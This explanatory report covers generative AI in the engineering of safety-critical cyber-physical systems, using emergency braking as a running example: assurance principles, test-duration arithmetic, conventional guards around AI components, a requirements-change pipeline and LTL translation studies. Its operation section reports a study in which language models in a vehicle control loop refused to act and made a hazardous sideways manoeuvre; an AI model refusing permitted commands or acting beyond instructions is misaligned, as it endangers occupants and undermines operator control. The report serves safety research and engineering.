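# Trustworthy generative AI in the engineering and operation of critical cyber-physical systems

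## What are critical cyber-physical systems, and where does generative AI enter their engineering?

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on a physical process. Aircraft, cars, factory robots and power grids depend on these systems. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Isaku and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts: sensors that measure the state of the physical world, a control unit that computes a response, actuators that carry it out, and a communication network that connects them. A system is critical when its failure can kill or injure people or cause great damage. Timing is part of correctness in these systems, because the right command can do as much harm as a wrong one if it arrives too late.

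Automatic emergency braking in a car is a simple example of a critical cyber-physical system. A radar and a camera measure the distance to the object ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing. Software divides the distance by the speed to get the time to collision. For example, a gap of 20 metres closing at 10 metres per second leaves 2 seconds. If that time falls below a threshold and the driver has not reacted, the software applies the brakes.

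The function can fail by not braking for a pedestrian, or by braking hard for something that is not there and causing a rear-end collision. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, uses needless braking as a worked example. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) takes its acceptance criterion from the standard, requiring that unintended braking be no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. This criterion is conservative because many needless stops end without a collision. With this limit on needless braking, engineers cannot make the system safe simply by making it brake more readily.

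### How a language model produces text

Generative AI means models that produce text, code, system models or commands. In this field they are mostly large language models. Such a model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words and symbols. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

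P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that these probabilities fit a very large body of existing text, and further training then favours answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The calculation itself does not check whether a statement is true of a particular car. A model that writes braking logic may read the distance from a signal that does not exist on the car's network, because code of this kind usually has such a signal. The invented name looks as ordinary as a real one because the same process produces both. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) lists invented signals among the faults that directly generated logic may contain, along with violated interfaces and ignored causal constraints.

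The choice of token also explains why answers vary. Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that a model has to complete the phrase "brake when time to collision falls below" and gives "1.5 seconds" a probability of 0.6, "2.0 seconds" 0.3 and other values the rest. If the software samples from these probabilities, about four runs in ten will produce something other than 1.5 seconds. Engineers can set the software to always choose the most likely token, which removes most of the variation. Some may remain because small rounding differences between runs can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and one changed token can change the rest of the answer.

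When the supplier updates the model, its parameters change, and so do its output probabilities. If 2.0 becomes more probable than 1.5, the same prompt produces a different braking rule even though the car maker has changed nothing.

This conflicts with how engineers build the embedded software inside devices. Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, point out that the traditional process relies on fixed requirements and tools to give a stable, auditable path from specification to implementation, and that a language model adds a probabilistic step to it. The practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), from fields including telecoms, defence and insurance, largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently, and does nothing else. The second and third conditions are harder to meet with a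 model that samples its output.

### At the desk or in the car

How much this matters depends on when the model is used. During engineering, the model writes a requirement, a diagram or a function, and somebody can read, test or discard it before any car runs it. Once compiled, generated braking logic will also normally compute the same result from the same inputs and internal state, even if the model that wrote it can produce different code from the same prompt.

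In run-time use, the model is part of the running system, along with the sensors, software and brakes, and its output takes effect at once. If that output varies between runs, so does the vehicle's behaviour. Run-time use also tolerates far less delay than use in development. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) measured roughly 15 to 110 seconds per generated function in a coding assistant for car software. That delay is only tiresome for a developer, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second.

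An error made during development can still reach a vehicle's brakes if every check misses it, but there is time for these checks, and they make up most of the lifecycle.

### Emergency braking from requirement to update

Development starts with requirements, which are numbered statements such as "the system shall command full braking when time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds". A standard-sized car involves hundreds of thousands of them, according to *GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025). Engineers record links from each requirement to the design, code, tests and person responsible, a practice called traceability. Someone who changes the 1.5-second threshold can then find every test that depends on it.

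Requirements also define the difference between verification and validation, which are easily confused. Verification checks that an artefact meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification and the system serve the real need in the real environment. Software that brakes at exactly 1.5 seconds, as specified, passes verification, but validation should show whether that is too late on a wet road.

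Lu and colleagues envisage language models spotting ambiguous, contradictory or missing requirements and proposing trace links for experts to confirm. IBM's *High-trust engineering domains and AI Agents* (2025) announced AI agents for this stage inside DOORS Next, a widely used requirements tool, with availability planned from 14 October 2025. IBM's stated principle is that the AI recommends and a human decides. The announcement shows that IBM expects customers, but it isn't evidence of use. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025), a review of around 60 published works, found that the car industry was only beginning to adopt generative AI tools, especially for generating code. It found fewer tools for requirements in industrial use, partly because companies hesitate to expose their intellectual property to an outside model.

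Next, in hazard analysis, engineers list the harms the system could cause, work back to the behaviour that would cause them, and rate the risk. The rating determines the integrity level, which sets how rigorous development must be. Cars use ASIL A to D, based on how severe the harm is, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. Industrial plants use SIL, and aircraft software uses DAL.

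*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) asked language models to do the opening step for emergency braking, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 returned 13 losses. Deaths and injuries from collisions head the list. It also includes whiplash and secondary collisions from inappropriate braking, so the list covers both failing to brake and braking when the car shouldn't. The model also listed loss of type approval and an emergency vehicle that cannot reach its destination. This is a demonstration with a research tool, and there is much less evidence of routine industrial use here than for code or tests.

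Engineers build a system model from the requirements and hazards. In model-based engineering, formal or semi-formal models replace documents as the main artefacts, and tools can check them for errors such as a component that expects a signal that nothing sends. SysML v2 is a standard language for such models, with a textual syntax that a language model can write. For emergency braking, a system model would show the sensors, object detection, time-to-collision calculation, braking decision and brake, and the signals between them.

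Pan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Automotive Software Development*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to take this function from requirements to a running simulation. They gave it the requirements and descriptions of the existing software components and signals. GPT-4o first wrote an event chain, an ordered list of processing steps with the inputs and outputs of each. It then turned the chain into a formal model that had to fit a predefined schema, wrote constraints that a tool could check against the model, and programmed each missing component as a separate Python class. A conventional code generator, with no language model in it, produced the code that joins the components. Because this step is deterministic, testing can concentrate on whether each generated component does its job. The team ran the result on a simple braking scenario in CARLA, a driving simulator. They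 presented it as a proof of concept, and production brake controllers do not usually run Python.

Industrial use is clearest in software. Zinovyeva and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services and the German car supplier AUMOVIO, built an assistant for C and C++, the languages used for most control software in cars. For each function, the assistant receives the signature and documentation, the full text of the linked requirements and, if one exists, a diagram of the required behaviour. Nine AUMOVIO developers used it for two weeks on their own production tasks. Four said they used it daily and four rarely. The researchers did not record whether developers committed the generated code or how heavily they edited it first, so the trial cannot show that generated code reached a car.

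General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors in 2026 that AI generates nearly 90% of its autonomy team's code, as Jalopnik reported in *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated* (2026). The team is developing a driving system, due in 2028, that lets the driver look away from the road. The figure does not show how closely people review the generated code.

Two surveys suggest that the practice is common across embedded software:

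- More than 80% of respondents to a survey by RunSafe Security use AI for tasks such as code generation, testing or documentation, and 83% have put AI-generated code into production systems, broadly or in limited cases, according to Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* (2026).
- In *The State of Embedded Software Quality and Safety 2025*, a survey of more than 750 developers, Black Duck found AI coding assistants in 89% of teams. A quarter of the organisations prohibit them, and 75% of those admit that their developers use them anyway.

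Both companies sell software security products, and the answers are self-reported. "Production" code can include both a routine that triggers braking and one that formats a diagnostic log, so the 83% figure does not measure how much safety-critical code a language model wrote. Still, Black Duck's second finding is hard to dismiss. A manufacturer that bans the tools cannot assume its code is free of their output.

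Testing ranks even higher than coding among the uses in the RunSafe survey, at 28% of respondents against 19%. For emergency braking, engineers write unit tests for single functions and driving scenarios for the whole system. According to *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2026), a good set of scenarios varies the road, traffic, weather and sensor errors, ties each scenario to a hazard and a safety goal, and measures results such as minimum distance and the severity of any remaining collision. Engineers now ask language models mainly for test cases. Sun and Staron held focus groups with ten senior experts from four companies in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. The communications company reported generating test cases "a lot", and the energy-control company had custom agents (language models that call tools and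 act on the results) for unit tests.

Engineers run some tests on a digital twin, a model of one particular physical system that they keep updated with data from that system. A twin could represent one specific car with its worn brake pads, rather than a type of car as an ordinary simulator does. Factories use twins too. Observer's *Mary Barra Pushes GM into A.I. and Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported that in October 2026 General Motors presented digital twins for its manufacturing line.

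An authority or assessor has to accept the system before it is sold. In many countries, UN Regulation 152 sets the conditions for approving emergency braking in cars. Engineers may also assemble an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about the system to evidence. It is called a safety case when the claims concern safety. For example, engineers might use test results to support a claim that needless braking is rarer than a stated rate. A standard may also require proof that the engineering tools can be relied on, which is called tool qualification. Participants in Sun and Staron's study already use AI agents to draft compliance documents, with human validation, but this does not show whether an assessor would accept the result.

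In operation, the first language models to reach drivers are doing low-risk work, where a wrong answer causes discomfort or delay. General Motors has announced an assistant that sets the temperature or maps charging stops on spoken request, and it will arrive by software update, first on the 2027 Cadillac Lyriq. The evidence for using language models in vehicle control is experimental. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tested them in a vehicle control loop, with a sample of 30. Some configurations had a tolerable average response time, but the slowest responses, refusals to act and speech-recognition errors remained decisive barriers to safe use. A tolerable average is not enough for emergency braking, which has to work whenever it is needed. The paper also classifies a sideways manoeuvre in response to an instruction about speed as hazardous. *Engineering Trustworthy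 Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), which covers power systems, vehicles and robots, argues that trustworthiness is not a property of the AI model alone and that engineers have to judge it against the domain's safety, timing and reliability requirements.

Each update repeats the earlier stages. Engineers change the software, follow the trace links to see what the change affects, repeat the tests and distribute the new version. They use language models to propose repairs and write regression tests, which check that the old behaviour still holds. Companies also use AI for the release itself, and deployment automation came close behind code generation in the RunSafe survey. But a car may stay on the road for fifteen years, and the model that helped write its braking software will probably be off the market long before then. Sun and Staron asked their participants about support and traceability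 ten years ahead. Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend logging the prompts, the context, the model's identity and the analysis reports. With such a log, a later engineer can see where a line of code came from, even if no available model would write it again.

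## Which assurance gaps does generative AI open?

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. Much of the evidence for an emergency braking system concerns the people who built it: who is responsible for each requirement, who reviewed the code, and whether the testers worked separately from the programmers. When a language model takes over part of this work, some of that evidence disappears or loses its value, which creates an assurance gap.

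### Principles written for human engineers

Bucaioni, Cicchetti and colleagues (2025) start from three principles that they see behind certification standards such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software: human responsibility, independent eyes and human-first. They wrote the paper, *Engineering Future Critical CPSs with Trustworthy GenAI Across the Lifecycle*, for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering.

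Human responsibility means that a person must answer for every engineering decision. A language model cannot do that, so an engineer has to answer for text or code that they did not write. Bucaioni and colleagues worry that people overtrust generated artefacts, and they criticise research that treats a model's output as equivalent to an engineer's work. They propose treating every automated step as a potential loss of control unless someone can formally justify its correctness. This strict rule would cover everything GPT-4o wrote in the braking demonstration by Pan and colleagues, and also the conventional code generator until someone had proved it correct.

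Independent eyes means that experts who took no part in the design carry out verification and validation. A language model can weaken this independence when it writes both the code and the tests, as the braking function shows. When the car ahead pulls away, the closing speed is negative, so the calculated time to collision is also negative and falls below the 1.5-second threshold. Code that doesn't treat this case separately will brake for a car that is getting further away. A model that overlooks the case when it writes the code may well overlook it again when it writes the tests, and then every test passes. Two engineers can also overlook the same case, but companies can at least assign the code and the tests to different people.

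Under the human-first principle, developers should consider ethical, legal and societal concerns alongside the usual technical qualities. The strain on this principle is harder to pin down, but the paper describes it as a tension between companies that want efficiency and a society that depends on transparent, accountable and fair systems. The braking threshold is a small example, since it trades missed pedestrians against needless stops. If a model fills in "1.5 seconds", it settles that trade-off, possibly without anyone noticing that the trade-off exists.

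The paper starts from the premise, taken from a position paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents for safety-critical cyber-physical systems. In engineering, this means that a language model may collaborate in a workflow that an assessor can certify, but may not act as a developer without human control. The paper does not argue for this premise or rebut the view that strong enough automatic checks could replace the human.

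The research agenda follows the three principles:

- For design, the authors want shared environments in which engineers and AI agents work together traceably, generated artefacts that carry their rationale with them, and interfaces through which engineers set limits on an AI component's behaviour.
- For assurance, they want people to be able to intervene while the work is going on, and assurance cases that stay current as generated content changes the system.
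- For society, they want governance that brings engineers, ethicists and regulators together, and "ethical assurance cases" that connect a system's behaviour to moral commitments.

The original principle behind the second item keeps the assessor out of the design. The paper restates it as a requirement that assurance become interactive, with a human in the loop, but an assessor who intervenes during design is no longer outside it. Early intervention may still be worthwhile, but the paper does not explain how the assessor would stay independent.

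The paper presents a vision and reports no experiments. It describes its contribution as "conceptual, methodological, and normative" and gives no evidence that any of the proposed methods would catch more errors than present practice. *The Human-First Manifesto for Safe and Responsible CPS & GenAI Engineering*, released in December 2025, turns the agenda into a public commitment. Its most concrete demand is that developers document their use of generative AI across the whole lifecycle. The manifesto is not binding, and the supporters it lists by name are the paper's six authors and two other people.

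Neither document says how much evidence would be enough. For failures that can kill, safety engineers often answer that question with a failure rate per hour.

### How long would testing take?

Even when critical software, such as the code that controls brakes, passes its tests, it matters who or what wrote it. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on the assurance of critical systems for decades, explain why in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024).

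Assurance is difficult because failures must be so rare. Airliners must not suffer catastrophic failures more often than about once in 10⁹ hours. For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby put the American record at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, or roughly 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average of 25 miles per hour. (They convert one death per billion miles to 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which appears to be an error, since the same speed gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.) A target of 10⁻⁸ per hour would therefore require a fatal accident rate about 25 times lower than that of human drivers. They think the public will expect a 100-fold or even 1,000-fold improvement, which would require a stricter target.

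Suppose that dangerous failures occur independently of one another at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is then:

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−rt)

To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, engineers need a test so long that a system with rate r would pass it at most one time in twenty:

e^(−rt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

For r = 10⁻⁸ this gives 3 × 10⁸ hours, or about 34,000 years for one car. A thousand test cars running day and night would need 34 years. For the aircraft target, Bloomfield and Rushby use the rougher rule that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about even. This gives them 10⁹ hours, or around 115,000 years.

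The calculation also assumes that:

- the test hours are a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the car;
- the testers recognise every dangerous failure;
- no failure occurs, since a single one raises the requirement from 3/r to about 4.7/r;
- the system stays the same throughout.

Real test programmes tend to fall short of these assumptions, so 34,000 years is, if anything, too optimistic. If the test routes have fewer wet nights than the customers' roads, the failure rate in the wet may be much higher than the result suggests. Testing must also start again from zero for each new software version, unless engineers can show that the change doesn't matter. Every supplier update to a language model that runs in the vehicle counts as a new version.

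Cars on the road accumulate hours much faster. A million of them, each driven for an hour a day, would reach 3 × 10⁸ hours in 300 days, but their owners would be exposed to the risk before that evidence was available.

Aircraft do get certified, because testing is only part of their evidence. If engineers have followed a rigorous process and are 95% sure that the system contains no dangerous fault, n hours without failure make another 10n likely, according to conservative Bayesian inference, a method cited by Bloomfield and Rushby. Intuitively, a badly faulty system would probably have failed during the test, and one that fails very rarely will probably last a while longer. The makers also don't need assurance for the whole lifetime at the start. If the few aircraft in service will fly 10⁵ hours in the first year, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to begin with, which takes six weeks on ten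 copies. Each year's experience then supports the next year's operation.

All of this depends on the initial 95%, which comes from engineers' ability to explain why the system works. They can't explain why a neural network works, because its behaviour depends on billions of individually adjusted weights, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that such components may not qualify for the shortcut.

Generated code is different because engineers can analyse the program before it goes into a car. Their prior confidence has to come from that analysis, since how a language model produced the program gives little reason to believe it is correct.

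### Trust the model, or guard it

Engineers can respond in two broad ways. Under what Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, they try to assure the AI element itself, for example by choosing its training data carefully, analysing and testing the element, and restricting what it does. Under the dependability perspective, they trust the element as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that they understand almost completely. The two perspectives are ends of a spectrum, and Bloomfield and Rushby work near the dependability end.

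They argue for guards because a guard only has to check the AI's action in the circumstance at hand, whereas assuring the AI itself would mean showing that it behaves safely in every circumstance. Engineers can also build and assure the guard by conventional means. A clear example is an AI-controlled drone that must stay within a certain airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it crosses the boundary. The safety argument for that hazard then depends very little on the AI.

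Language models have improved a great deal since Bloomfield and Rushby published their objection in July 2024. The objection still applies because it concerns what engineers can explain about a component, and better answers from the model don't help them explain it.

The same idea applies during engineering, with a verification tool as the guard. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, it doesn't matter how a design was produced if it passes tools that engineers have built and assured conventionally. A language model can write a formal version of a requirement, a tool can report what is wrong with it, and the model can try again until the tool accepts it. The approach fails when a proposal lies outside what the tool can analyse. Their example is an aeroplane with different left and right sides, which an aerodynamic simulator may not be able to handle. A tool also checks only the properties that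 somebody thought to state.

Perception makes a self-driving car difficult to guard. The guard must locate other road users, and doing this from camera images usually takes machine learning. If the guard uses the same model of the surroundings as the system it guards, both will miss any pedestrian absent from that model.

The Uber crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how perception can fail even when the sensors work. The test car's radar detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly changed its classification between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and "unknown". It never established where she was heading, and the car hit and killed her. Even a flawless check of the planned path could have approved it, because the check would have relied on the same faulty picture of the road. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the car combined its sensor data particularly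 poorly and that developers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

Engineers could instead use conventional emergency braking as the guard, since it can detect an obstacle without machine learning. But it is designed for forward collisions, which are only some of the hazards; one American study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that the systems of the time helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. The guard may also brake hard for a cardboard box that the main system has correctly identified and is preparing to drive over.

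Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend layers of protection. A second AI system, with different perception software, monitors the first and intervenes early, perhaps by changing lanes. The conventional guard remains as the last resort. If two AI systems each fail once in 10,000 demands, they fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are independent. Nobody can feasibly demonstrate that independence, and a difficult scene is likely to make both fail. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore credit the second AI system only with making the guard's crude interventions rarer. They also suggest using different conventional guards for different conditions, or making the environment easier, for instance by giving an automated shuttle bus its own track.

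This argument is good where simple sensors can measure the boundary of safe behaviour, such as a limit on altitude, pressure or position. For a car in a city it is still only a plan, and the paper recommends building and evaluating such architectures.

### Four gaps in systems that act

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a 2026 survey by Al-Refai and colleagues, covers AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. It found the same four gaps in all these fields, under different names.

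The first gap is that generative AI lacks safety guarantees when conditions change or someone attacks the system. Researchers mostly evaluate power-grid agents on standard test grids, curated tasks and records of past disturbances. Car engineers define the roads and weather in which an automated driving system may operate, but no field yet systematically maps the conditions under which an agent's guarantees hold.

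Evaluation is another gap. Most studies report whether the agent completed its task. One proposal is that they also report the rate of unsafe actions, the severity of limit violations, and how often humans had to override the agent. This matters for engineering tools too. A tool that finds 12 of the 13 losses in a hazard analysis scores well on task completion, even if the one it missed is a collision with a pedestrian.

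The survey also found that developers seldom combine formal verification with run-time monitoring. They may have proved that a robot's low-level safety controller works, while nobody has verified the plan that the language model passes to it. The survey warns against relying on such a controller as a backstop without measuring the remaining risk.

The last gap is in human oversight. Explanations of a vehicle's decisions often come after the event, which helps an accident investigator but not an operator who has to step in. Developers also lack a common way to state when an agent may advise, when it needs approval and when it may act alone.

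The survey's ratings fit the case for guards. Of its nine classes of agent design, only the one that separates the model that reasons from the component with permission to act gets a high rating for safety. Several power-grid agents already work roughly like this, with a language model interpreting the operator's request and a conventional solver calculating the state of the grid. The ratings are the survey's own qualitative judgements, though, and they concern agents in operation more than tools that write requirements or code.

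### Where the gaps fall in the lifecycle

The gaps matter more at some stages than at others. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, state that no modern aircraft accident resulted from a failure of verification. They trace all such failures to requirements validation, the step that should establish that the safety requirements cover every hazard. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function whose developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. They list no accidents to support the general claim, but it comes from long experience in the field.

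If the pattern holds for generated work, an error in a requirement or hazard list is more dangerous than one in the code, because later checks compare the code with the requirement. Public figures such as General Motors' 90% concern the code. However, the aviation record reflects code reviews, static analysis and testing that Bloomfield and Rushby describe as slow and expensive, and companies that generate far more code may not keep up that effort.

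Verification also includes the easily forgotten task of showing that any part of the implementation that does not come from the requirements can do no unacceptable harm. Software libraries have always introduced such parts, because a program that needs two functions may include a library of hundreds. A language model also introduces them when it adds a useful feature that nobody requested.

The table arranges the gaps by stage, with evidence that could narrow each one.

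| Stage | What becomes doubtful | Evidence that could narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Whether a fluent statement is correct and nothing is missing | Validation by people who know the real environment |
| Hazard analysis | Whether the list is complete and the risk ratings are sound | Comparison with independent expert analyses |
| System model | Whether its components and signals exist and fit together | Automatic checks, plus a review of what the model leaves out |
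| Code | Whether it does what the specification requires and nothing harmful besides | Proof, static analysis and tests from an independent source |
| Simulation and testing | Whether the test conditions match those in use, including rare ones | Measured agreement between the simulation and the real system |
| Operation | Whether a wrong output can reach the brakes or the grid | An assured guard and defined limits on what the AI may do |
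| Review, at every stage | Whether the reviewer is independent and notices errors | Measured detection rates for known errors |
| Certification and updates | Whether earlier evidence still applies after a change | Records of AI use, evidence about the tools, and repeated checks |

One gap does not fit into any row. In the traditional process, engineers writing the specification or the code sometimes find a dangerous situation that the hazard analysis missed. They report it to the systems engineers, who may add a hazard and a safety requirement and repeat the validation. For example, a programmer working on the braking function might ask what should happen when the car ahead pulls away. If a language model writes the function, it may handle the case correctly, handle it wrongly or make an assumption about it, and the question may never reach anyone who could change the requirement.

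## Can language models write and compare requirements reliably?

When a car maker revises a specification, its suppliers must find every change before they can adapt their designs. The documents can run to hundreds of pages, and section numbers and titles may differ between versions. In *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a language-model tool for finding these changes. They work at the German branch of the car supplier DENSO and at the University of Oldenburg. Parts of their toolchain are already in industrial use.

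### Why one large prompt missed changes

The first version asked a language model to summarise a section of the new document, find the matching sections of the old one and list the changes, all in a single call and in a fixed data format. The model invented content and skipped instructions, and changing the prompt to fix one fault tended to cause others. Larger models reduced these problems but never eliminated them.

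Deletions are especially easy to miss because a deleted sentence leaves nothing in the new text for the model to process. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested 14 models by giving them an original text and a copy with parts removed, then asking what was missing. Even the strongest models of the time had difficulty. Putting a visible marker at each gap improved results by 35.7% on average. Newer models may do better, but an ordinary file-comparison program can already do this task perfectly if the rest of the text is unchanged. Suppliers need a language model for the harder case, in which the customer has also moved and reworded sections.

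### Small steps with checks between them

Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the tool on four principles:

- Divide the work into small tasks, each with a defined input and output.
- Use a classical algorithm wherever one is good enough, without wrapping it in a language model.
- Strengthen the language-model steps with methods from safety engineering, such as using several different models, letting them vote, or going back to the last good result after a failure.
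- Check each output against necessary conditions, which any correct answer has to meet. Failing such a check suggests that the answer is wrong, but passing it doesn't prove that the answer is right.

The new pipeline first splits both PDFs into sections, using either heading numbers and page layout or a neural document parser. It stores each section in a database under a stable identifier, so engineers can repeat a later step without parsing the documents again. It then processes the new document one section at a time.

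Suppose that section 3.7 of an old braking specification read "the system shall command full braking when time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds", and that section 4.2 of the new one has "may" instead of "shall". The pipeline handles section 4.2 in three steps:

1. **Summary.** A language model summarises the section under an instruction not to paraphrase. Because the summary keeps the original words, a simple program can compare it with the source.
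2. **Retrieval.** A language model looks through the old sections and returns the identifiers of the relevant ones, here 3.7. An ordinary program then fetches the text, so the model has no opportunity to alter it.
3. **Comparison.** A language model compares the two texts, if necessary looking for one kind of change at a time, such as altered numbers, "shall" turned into "may", or new definitions. For each change it returns a description and the exact words from both versions. If one version has no such words, it returns "not in v1" or "not in v2".

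Since the retrieval step returns only identifiers, the results of several models are easy to combine. A majority vote would discard any section that only one model found. The union keeps every section that any model found, so it misses fewer relevant sections but includes more irrelevant ones. The team used the union in its test and then filtered out bad matches with a text-similarity check.

The check uses TF-IDF, a decades-old method that turns a text into a list of word weights. A word gets a high weight if it is frequent in this section and rare in the others, so "collision" will usually count for more than "system". The similarity of texts A and B, with weight lists a and b, is:

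s(A, B) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It ranges from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts with the same mix of words. A retrieved old section should resemble the new section more closely than old sections picked at random do. For K random sections from outside the retrieved set, the check therefore expects:

s(new section, retrieved section) > s(new section, random section k), for k = 1, …, K

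It raises a warning if at least α percent of these inequalities fail. The test used α = 30, so with ten random sections, a match fails the check when three or more of them resemble the new section at least as closely as the match does.

Similar checks apply to the comparison step. If the model reports "not in v1" for the braking sentence in section 4.2, a program compares the sentence with section 3.7, finds nearly the same words and issues a warning. Another check uses language inference, a technique for judging whether one statement follows from others, and warns if the description of a change contradicts the quoted excerpts.

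All of these checks examine only the changes that the model has reported. If the model misses the switch from "shall" to "may", there is nothing to check. The similarity score won't reveal the switch either, because one word hardly affects the score, even when it turns an obligation into an option.

### The test on Automotive SPICE

DENSO's own specifications are confidential, so the published test compares versions 3.1 and 4.0 of Automotive SPICE, a standard model for assessing development processes in the car industry. Each version is around 150 pages long. Engineers revised the reference list of matching sections. Comparing the documents section by section retrieved matches much better than the single large prompt did, and combining the matches from three open models gave a recall of 0.79. The similarity check then raised precision to 0.87 "with only a small recall drop".

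Recall is the share of relevant sections that the tool finds, and precision is the share of its finds that are relevant. Out of 100 relevant sections, the union finds 79 and misses 21. If the check removed none of the 79, a precision of 0.87 would mean about 91 retrieved sections, 12 of them irrelevant. An engineer loses some time reading the irrelevant ones. The 21 missing sections matter more because the comparison step never receives their text, so it may report an altered requirement as new or fail to detect that an obligation has disappeared.

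All three models missed those 21 sections. If their misses had been independent, each model would have had to miss about 59 of the 100 sections, since 0.59³ ≈ 0.21. Unless each model did miss that many, they tended to miss the same sections, and a fourth model of the same kind may not help much.

The pipeline may also miss a whole section that the customer has deleted, because its searches start from the sections of the new document. A short program could list the old sections that no search returned, but the paper does not describe one.

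The three models were small, with 20 to 32 billion parameters, and a larger one might well find more. The figures cover only the retrieval of sections. Cheng and colleagues do not report what share of the actual changes reaches the final list, and they give no numbers for the "substantial efficiency gains" seen in industrial use. The test supports splitting up the work, but it doesn't show that a supplier can stop reading the specification.

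After finding the changes, the pipeline passes them to a SysML v2 model, where a compiler can detect some errors. Requirements written in plain English can't be compiled unless someone first translates them into a formal language.

### Translating a requirement into logic

A common formal language for requirements is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how true-or-false statements change over a sequence of steps. G means "always", F "eventually", X "in the next step" and U "until". An arrow means "if … then". Tools can check whether a requirement written in LTL conflicts with others, and later whether a design satisfies it.

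Take the requirement "The system shall command emergency braking only when the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds". Let b stand for "the system commands emergency braking" and d for "the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds". The correct translation is:

G(b → d)

A plausible mistranslation reverses the arrow:

G(d → b)

Both are valid logic and use the right terms, but they forbid different things:

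| Situation | G(b → d), correct | G(d → b), reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Danger, car brakes | allowed | allowed |
| Danger, car doesn't brake | allowed | forbidden |
| No danger, car brakes | forbidden | allowed |
| No danger, car doesn't brake | allowed | allowed |

An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The reversed formula therefore permits hard braking on an empty road, which the requirement was meant to prevent.

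Language models make this kind of mistake with real requirements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from seven software specifications. Each model translated each requirement five times, for 450 translations in all. One requirement permits manual override except under two named conditions. The models often wrote a formula that permits override when neither condition holds but doesn't forbid it when one does. Only 17% of the translations of this requirement were correct, and four of the six models failed in all five attempts.

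Under another requirement, only the person who started a call can talk, and everyone else can only listen. Many translations covered the talker or the listeners but not both. Missing logic of this kind was the most frequent error in the study, with 32 cases. A requirement's structure mattered more than its length, and all the models translated a long requirement with an explicit "until" without difficulty.

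The models' translations also varied from run to run. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate on the first attempt but the least consistent. Only 37% of its pairs of translations had the same form. Some of the differing formulas meant the same thing, but an engineer needs to know temporal logic to recognize this.

Industrial requirements are usually harder. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. GPT-4o recognised 98.5% of the individual facts in them, such as sensor states and thresholds, but often combined them incorrectly. In one case, a navigation system had to eventually select one of four calculation types after entering a mode. GPT-4o left out the F ("eventually") operator, so its formula required the selection immediately.

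The researchers then had the model break each requirement into a tree of conditions and relations, and used fixed rules to turn the tree into a formula. Accuracy doubled with the same language model. This supports the second principle of Cheng and colleagues, since a classical algorithm took over the part that the model did badly.

Companies can run smaller models in-house, which keeps their requirements confidential. In *LTLGuard* (2026), Andresel, Mateis and colleagues tested models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, giving them similar solved examples and restricting their output to valid grammar. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), Quansah and Bonnah trained a model specifically to translate requirements into logical formulas and rewarded it for formulas that pass logic checks.

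| Study | Requirements and method | Formally valid | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 112 from spacecraft, GPT-4o prompted directly | 89.3% | 43.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | The same 112, with a tree and fixed rules | 100% | 88.4% |
| Andresel and colleagues | 70 curated, best result with a small model | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Held-out examples from 13 fields, specially trained model | 86% | 28% |
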